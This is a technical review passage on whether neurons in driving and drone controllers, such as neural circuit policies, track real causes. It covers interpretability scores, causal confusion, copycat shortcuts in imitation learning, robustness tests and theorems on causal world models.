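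The success rates also can't isolate the effect of the equation, because the NCP differs from its rivals in both its units and its wiring. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) varied these separately in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*. They tested two models of the connection between neurons, each in sparse NCP wiring and in fully connected networks, on lane keeping in a photorealistic simulator. In chemical synapses, the kind in the NCP equation, the effect of a signal depends on the receiving neuron's state and a target value. Electrical synapses transmit signals more directly. Chemical synapses gave noticeably better results than electrical ones, and NCP wiring did better than full connection with either kind.

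This is better evidence for a helpful bias because it separates the synapse model from the wiring. But it measures how well the network drives, which can improve without any single neuron tracking a cause. For example, the network might be easier to train or less sensitive to noise.

### Measuring whether a neuron tracks one factor

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, replace judgement by eye with a numerical measure. They ask whether each neuron tracks one factor of the robot's behaviour or a mixture of several. Since nobody knows in advance what the factors are, they derive them from the neurons with decision trees:

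1. Run the trained controller and record each neuron's activity along with known facts about the situation, such as the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error.
2. For each neuron, train a decision tree to predict its activity from those facts. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car is more than 0.2 metres to the right of the centre.
3. Treat each path through the tree as one factor. A path might be "right of the centre and pointing left".
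4. Measure how neatly the neurons and the factors correspond.

The first of three scores is the variance of a neuron's activity within each path, which is low if the neuron behaves consistently in the same situation.

The second is the mutual information gap. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each path $P_k$, the gap compares the most informative neuron, $z^{*}$, with the runner-up, $z'$:

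$$\text{gap}_k=\frac{I(z^{*};P_k)-I(z';P_k)}{H(P_k)}$$

Here $H(P_k)$ is the total uncertainty about whether the path applies. If that is 1 bit, and the best neuron provides 0.7 bits and the second-best provides 0.3, the gap is 0.4. Wang and colleagues average the gap over all paths and add a correction for paths that overlap. The third score, modularity, is high if each neuron is informative about only one path.

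The driving networks were trained on about 200,000 pairs of images and control commands, then run in VISTA, a simulator built from real driving data. CfC is a variant of the liquid network that replaces the differential equation with a direct formula.

| Network | Variance (lower is better) | Mutual information gap (higher is better) | Modularity (higher is better) | Paths per neuron (fewer is simpler) |
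|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no memory | 0.0124 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 4.88 |
| GRU | 0.0158 | 0.161 | 0.980 | 3.88 |
| LSTM | 0.0172 | 0.195 | 0.985 | 4.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0151 | 0.159 | 0.977 | 5.25 |
| CfC | 0.0191 | 0.139 | 0.968 | 5.50 |
| NCP | 0.0068 | 0.390 | 0.977 | 4.12 |

The NCP has by far the lowest variance and twice the LSTM's mutual information gap. The LSTM has the highest modularity, and the GRU needs the fewest paths. Wang and colleagues consider the NCP the most interpretable network overall, which is reasonable if the gap matters most. They don't report how much the driving results varied between training runs, although they trained five networks of each type for their two other tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a simulated animal run. The NCP had the largest gap on those tasks too.

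The poor result for CfC is some evidence against the idea that liquid units make neurons readable. It had the highest variance and the lowest modularity of the six, and almost the lowest gap. CfC units aren't identical to LTC units, but the comparison suggests that the NCP's advantage comes at least partly from its layered wiring. The choice of which neurons to measure may also matter. Wang and colleagues measured only the command neurons in the NCP but the whole recurrent state in the LSTM, though they kept the numbers of cells comparable.

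Wang and colleagues checked whether the scores reflect what people find easy to understand by comparing them with the size of each explanation, which an earlier study had linked to people's response times and satisfaction. The mutual information gap matched explanation size best, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.77 for driving. With only six networks, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

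The measure also depends on which facts the researchers record. If a neuron responds to a shadow that usually falls across the right side of the lane, a tree with no variable for shadows may describe the neuron in terms of lane position instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen facts may not capture everything the controller has learned. They also note that their trees use a single moment, so a tree can't distinguish a neuron that remembers a past event from one that responds to the current image.

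A high score therefore shows a more precise correlation, but it is not evidence of a causal role. It can still be used to predict what removing a neuron should do. If one command neuron carries most of the information about the car being right of the lane centre, removing it should impair steering there and have little effect elsewhere.

Small networks have an advantage because researchers can test them almost exhaustively. Apart from the motor neuron, Hasani's controller has 18 neurons, which form 153 pairs and 262,143 groups of any size. A computer could run the controller on a short fixed video with each group removed in turn, which would be impossible for a network of 512 cells.

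## Driving in unfamiliar conditions

A driving network can drive well by relying on something that accompanies the real cause, as long as the two keep occurring together. The invented cell that responded only to studded paving matched the presence of a stopped pedestrian in 180 of 200 clips, and another 200 clips from the same streets would give much the same result. But in a city where the paving appears in half the clips and is unrelated to where people stop, the match would fall to about 100 in 200, no better than chance. A cell that responded to the pedestrian would work as before. Researchers therefore often cite good driving in unfamiliar conditions as evidence that a network has learned causes.

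Driving well in unfamiliar conditions is evidence that a planner tracks the real cause only if those conditions separate the cause from the features that usually appear with it. Rain doesn't separate a pedestrian from the paving, so a planner that relies on the paving could still pass a test in the rain. Failure is ambiguous too, because rain may obscure the pedestrian so badly that even a planner that relies on the pedestrian makes mistakes.

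### Causal confusion

Many driving models learn by imitation, meaning they are trained to output what a human driver did in recorded drives. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two such models. Model A's images include the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, while Model B gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, B brakes for pedestrians, but A has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

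Covering the light would change model A's output, so the light has a causal role inside the model. A memory cell that stored the state of the light would also pass the ablation and state-swap tests, even though the light is an effect of braking and not a reason to brake.

De Haan and colleagues attribute the correlation between the light and the driver's action to their shared past. The previous scene and action influence everything in the current image, including parts the driver ignores. Suppose a driver brakes in 98% of the frames in which the light is on, but in only 5% of frames overall. Imitation learning fits the 98%, or $P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})$. If someone switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would brake in only 5% of them, which in Pearl's notation is $P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))$. A model needs this second probability when it drives,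 because its own actions now determine when the light comes on.

Researchers tested the idea in simple control tasks and video games by adding the player's previous action to the input, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks that were given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In Pong, adding it reduced the error on held-out recordings but also lowered the score in actual play.

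They reprint results from a team led by Dequan Wang, which trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V. Only one of the two versions received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded drives (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

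The version with more information predicted the recordings better and drove worse. This is typical of causal confusion, but these figures don't show which input the network wrongly relied on. A direct test would be to change only the past positions and check whether the steering changes too.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy also depends on intervention. They train one network with random parts of its input hidden, so that it learns a way of acting for every possible subset of the input. More recordings of the same kind would not identify the right subset, so they find it by letting the network act, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions.

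### Repeating the last action

A network with a memory can learn to predict the driver's next action by repeating the last one it saw. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem and illustrate it with a car waiting at a red light. If the clip has 300 frames and the driver moves off once, when the light turns green, a model that always repeats the driver's previous action gets 298 of the 299 predictions right. But when the model drives the car itself, it repeats its own last action and never moves off.

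They expect the problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the network can work out past actions from its inputs. Both conditions usually hold in driving, but their experiments used six simulated robots that learned to walk, hop or reach from demonstrations. The networks received joint positions from the last two moments. From these they could infer speed, which they needed, but also the previous action.

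To measure copying, Wen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the hopping robot, the prediction error was 0.0011 with the imitator and 0.0086 with the expert. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

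Recurrent memory did not solve the problem. In three tasks, a recurrent network earned less reward than a network that received only the current positions. It earned slightly more in two tasks and much more in only one.

Wen and colleagues then trained the network's internal features to contain as little information as possible about the previous action, beyond what the next action already provides. In the hopping task, this increased the error on recorded data about tenfold but raised the reward from 293 to 683. This is better evidence than the GTA V results, because the researchers targeted the suspect information and performance improved. But they report no significant improvement yet in tasks that use images, which are closer to driving.

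Copying could easily produce a misleading label for a memory cell. People brake for pedestrians who are waiting to cross, so a cell that stores "the car is braking" will be active in most clips with a waiting pedestrian. Copying a high value into it may make the planner slow down, as we would expect if the cell stored "pedestrian waiting". A similar mistake is possible when the car has stopped. According to *MOON* (2026), Codevilla and colleagues found that a driving model given its own speed can learn that a stopped car tends to stay stopped.

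### Shortcuts in recent driving models

Recent work finds that shortcuts are still common, although most of it concerns models without a recurrent memory. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera images given to a planner called DrivoR with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features can show where the road goes and how busy it usually is, but not who is there now. The planner still received a navigation command and the car's current speed, as well as the car's acceleration on NAVSIM.

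| Planner's information about the scene | NAVSIM score (version 1) | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Features from earlier drives | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| None | 72.9 | 2.4% |

On NAVSIM, the planner lost only 2.6 points when it could no longer see the traffic. Löwens and colleagues attribute this partly to cautious driving and partly to the car's own motion at the start of each test. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the planner can continue to brake. Since NAVSIM scores only four seconds of driving, this is often good enough. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with longer routes, and each one starts with the car at a standstill, so the planner can't infer what to do from its initial speed.

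A test in the RealEngine simulator separated the road from the traffic more directly. In open loop, the planner without cameras scored 87.1, slightly above the 86.6 of the planner with cameras. In closed loop with extra road users inserted, the planner without cameras scored 28.1, compared with 53.8 for the planner with cameras.

Löwens and colleagues trained the ordinary camera-based planner without data from Pittsburgh and then tested it there. It scored 42.7 on the second version of NAVSIM, compared with 39.0 when the training data included Pittsburgh, so it had evidently not memorised the streets. But this test couldn't show whether the planner relied on the human driver's braking as a shortcut, because that braking is as informative in a new city as in a familiar one.

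Blocking one shortcut may lead a network to use another. *Aero-VPA* (2026), which trains a controller for fast drone flight, reports that the network copied the last velocity command it had received. With that command withheld, the network relied on the drone's measured velocity instead.

Memory can also improve driving. *AR-WAM* (2026) tested planners on 138 complete recorded drives and let them carry visual history from frame to frame. Its own planner had fewer at-fault collisions than SimWAM, which plans afresh from each frame, and visual memory accounted for most of its overall lead. This is evidence that memory can hold useful information, but the test would not reveal every kind of copying. The images came from the recordings regardless of what the model planned, so if a planner wrongly stayed at a green light, the images would still show the car moving again a moment later.

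The benefit also depends on what the memory stores. *Not All History Helps* finds that plans carried over from the previous cycle can go out of date when the car brakes, stops or moves off. The paper's system had smaller path errors and fewer collisions when it used one frame of planning history than when it used two or four.

However, harm from history isn't always due to copying. *MOON* studies robots that follow written directions and sometimes need to turn back after a mistake. Their stored images made turning back harder, but most of the harm remained when the researchers replaced those images with noise or with the same number of copies of the current image. So the content of the history was not the main problem.

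A better driving score also doesn't show that a model is less confused about causes. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes poor closed-loop driving to causal confusion, and its method completed 48.64% of Bench2Drive routes successfully. The method may have reduced the confusion, but the success rate would also rise if the model had become better at detecting vehicles. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) examines the shortcut more directly and reports that its planner relies less on the car's own motion after a redesign. The same uncertainty affects driving models that reason in words. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is impossible to tell from standard driving scores whether gains come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts in the language.

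### Tests of liquid networks

The main experiments offered as evidence for causal memory use liquid networks. On the private test track, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues added random noise to the camera images while the networks drove the car. The noise had a variance of 0.1 to 0.3, or a standard deviation of 0.32 to 0.55, which is severe if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The LSTM had predicted the recorded drives slightly better than the NCP, but it drove badly with this noise, and the NCP drove better. The result fits the view in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) that a low error on recordings is necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

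It is weaker evidence that the NCP tracks causes, since random noise hides lane markings and misleading shadows equally. The NCP may have done better for several other reasons:

- **Smoothing.** A unit that keeps a share $a$ of its old value at each frame, and takes the rest from a noisy input, reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{(1-a)/(1+a)}$. The liquid unit in the earlier example kept 85% of its value per frame when its input was strong, which would cut the noise to about 28%. This would help whatever the unit tracked.
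- **Size.** A standard LSTM with 64 units and 32 inputs has about 25,000 learned parameters, over 20 times as many as the NCP's controller, which makes it easier to fit accidental details of the training drives.
- **Regularisation.** This is a general name for anything that discourages a network from fitting such details. The NCP's sparse wiring may have this effect, and training an LSTM on noisy images might have it too.
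- **Image processing.** The heatmaps that Hasani compared use only the convolutional layers, yet they differed between networks. So these layers had learned different things, and they may account for the difference in driving.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training an LSTM of similar size on noisy images and by connecting both controllers to the same fixed convolutional layers.

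Vorbach and colleagues' drone experiments, described in the last section, test a different kind of shift. Even in clear weather, a drone that makes a small error sees the forest from a position that the demonstrator never visited. The NCP may have done so much better on the trail of markers because it learned that the markers determine the route, or because it made smaller or smoother errors early on and so stayed where the views were familiar. Starting every network from the same displaced positions would help distinguish these explanations.

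Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) changed the surroundings much more in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. They trained networks on human demonstrations of flying a real drone towards a target in a forest, and tested them without retraining in very different-looking surroundings, including other seasons and an urban setting. They concluded that only the liquid networks were robust enough to transfer, and that these networks had learned to ignore irrelevant features.

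This is the most relevant of the three experiments because changing the background separates the target from the trees around it. A network that steered by the trees should fail in town. But a network that followed the target's colour would pass as easily as one that recognised the object. And while the target is in view, the network can steer by the current image alone, so a successful flight is weak evidence of what the memory holds.

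Network size is a possible explanation here as well. *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024), a later drone study, compares networks of 34 liquid neurons with an LSTM about 25 times as large. The liquid networks also receive the time elapsed since the last frame, which an ordinary LSTM does not.

Some recurrent controllers adjust their weights as they drive. Lemmel and colleagues report that controllers that did this at every time step adapted when conditions changed, while controllers with fixed weights deteriorated. The study's models included a relative of the liquid network. After an adjustment, a cell may no longer track what it did before, so researchers would need to check its label again.

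### A theorem about robust agents

There is a mathematical argument that robust behaviour does require causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision to maximise some measure of success, called utility. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy:

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

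Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $U$ the utility. They prove that if the regret stays small under a wide enough set of shifts, an observer who knows the utility can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The error in the model's probabilities is zero when the regret is zero and grows in proportion to the regret when it is small.

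This made-up example shows how decisions can reveal causes. A driver approaches a crossing that is out of sight and must choose whether to slow down. Slowing is worth 0.8. Keeping speed is worth 1 if nobody crosses and 0 if somebody does. Pedestrians cross only when their signal is green. A researcher sets the signal to green with probability $q$ and to red otherwise, and tells the driver the value of $q$.

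If people cross half the time when the signal is green, keeping speed is worth $1-0.5q$ on average, so the best choice changes at $q=0.4$. An observer who sees the driver switch at 0.4 can infer that a green signal leads to crossing with probability $0.2/0.4=0.5$. If the driver is imperfect but never loses more than 0.02, the switch could come anywhere between 0.36 and 0.44, and the estimate would lie between 0.45 and 0.56. If the researcher instead lays studded paving with probability $q$ and leaves the signal alone, a good driver makes the same choice at every value of $q$, because the paving doesn't affect crossing.

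The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must do well under every "local" intervention on the environment's variables, and under every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable, such as forcing a signal to green or moving a car one metre to the left.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the result also covers agents that do equally well without being told.
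- The decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine the utility.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The proof also excludes a few finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

Driving tests cover only a tiny part of this range. Ten yes-or-no variables allow 30 interventions on a single variable, since each can be forced on, forced off or reversed, and the theorem also requires mixtures of these in any proportion. The track experiment used one kind of noise at a few strengths. A change of season alters many variables at once, but only in one combination. A network could pass all these tests by relying on a variable that accompanied the cause in every test. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still implies some causal knowledge, but their theorem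 doesn't establish which parts.

The third condition also fits closed-loop driving poorly, because slowing down may encourage a pedestrian to cross. It does suit a model that only forecasts the pedestrian's path. Richens and Everitt think the result can be extended to decisions that change the environment, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with such an extension in 2025. *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Comparing it with Richens and Everitt's result suggests that coping with new environments takes more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

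The theorem does not identify which cells represent a cause, because it reconstructs the causal model from the agent's behaviour. Two networks that behave identically yield the same model, even if one stores "pedestrian waiting" in a single cell and the other spreads it over 500.

Yamin and colleagues come closer by proving something about memory itself. Imagine two roads that look identical, one dry and one icy, where a car can notice the ice only from how it handled earlier in the drive. At the same point before a junction, the icy road requires early braking and the dry road does not. An agent that does nearly as well as possible on both must have different contents in its memory at that point. The theorem gives a minimum for the difference:

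$$\text{TV}\geq 1-\eta_{\text{dry}}-\eta_{\text{icy}},\qquad \eta=\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the memory contents follow the same distribution on both roads and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result, $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is how much worse the wrong action is than the right one, $\rho$ is the minimum probability that a good agent reaches the junction, and $\gamma^t$ is the discount for events $t$ steps ahead. If $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} = 0.05$, $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}} = 1$, $\rho = 1$ and $\gamma^t = 0.5$ on both roads, each $\eta$ is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8. Someone who could read the whole memory could then correctly identify which of two equally likely roads the car was on with a probability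 of at least 90%.

But the difference may be spread over the whole hidden state. It may also come from something that accompanies the cause. If snow always appeared beside the road before the icy stretch in the test, a memory of the snow would be enough to produce the difference.

### Which feature does the cell follow?

To find out what a cell tracks, a researcher has to record it when the supposed cause occurs without the event that usually accompanies it, or the reverse. The researcher first writes down the cell's label, such as "active while a pedestrian waits at the kerb", and the accompanying event most likely to be mistaken for that cause. Given the copycat results, an obvious candidate is the car's own braking.

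In ordinary drives, a waiting pedestrian and braking go together, but in a simulator the researcher can override the brakes. On some runs the car keeps its speed although a pedestrian is waiting, and on others it brakes on an empty street. The researcher then repeats all four combinations of pedestrian and braking in unfamiliar conditions, such as a rainy night in a town that was not in the training data. As with the eight pedestrian scenes, the events should start at random times, and the runs should be compared at the same spot on the road.

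Let $y$ be the cell's average activity in each combination. One possible score is

$$F=\frac{y_{\text{pedestrian only}}-y_{\text{braking only}}}{y_{\text{both}}-y_{\text{neither}}}$$

It is 1 for a cell that follows only the pedestrian, −1 for a cell that follows only the braking, and 0 for a cell that responds equally to each. These are invented results for one cell:

| Conditions | Both | Pedestrian only | Braking only | Neither | $F$ |
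|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar streets by day | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| New town on a rainy night | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.67 |

The cell mostly follows the pedestrian by day, so its label looks right, but at night it mostly follows the car's braking, perhaps because the pedestrian is hard to see. In ordinary drives, the pedestrian and the braking mostly occur together or not at all, and if only those cases were tested, the cell would seem to work almost as well at night as by day. Other things that tend to appear with pedestrians, such as the studded paving, need to be tested with their own set of scenes.

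The score shows what the cell tracks but not whether the planner uses it. To test whether it does, the researcher repeats the runs on fixed video with the cell held at its "neither" value and compares the planned speeds. If holding the cell raises the planned speed past a waiting pedestrian by day but makes no difference at night, the cell has a causal role only by day. If the cell stops responding at night, the denominator of $F$ is close to zero and the score is meaningless. If the planner still slows down for the pedestrian, it must be getting the information some other way.
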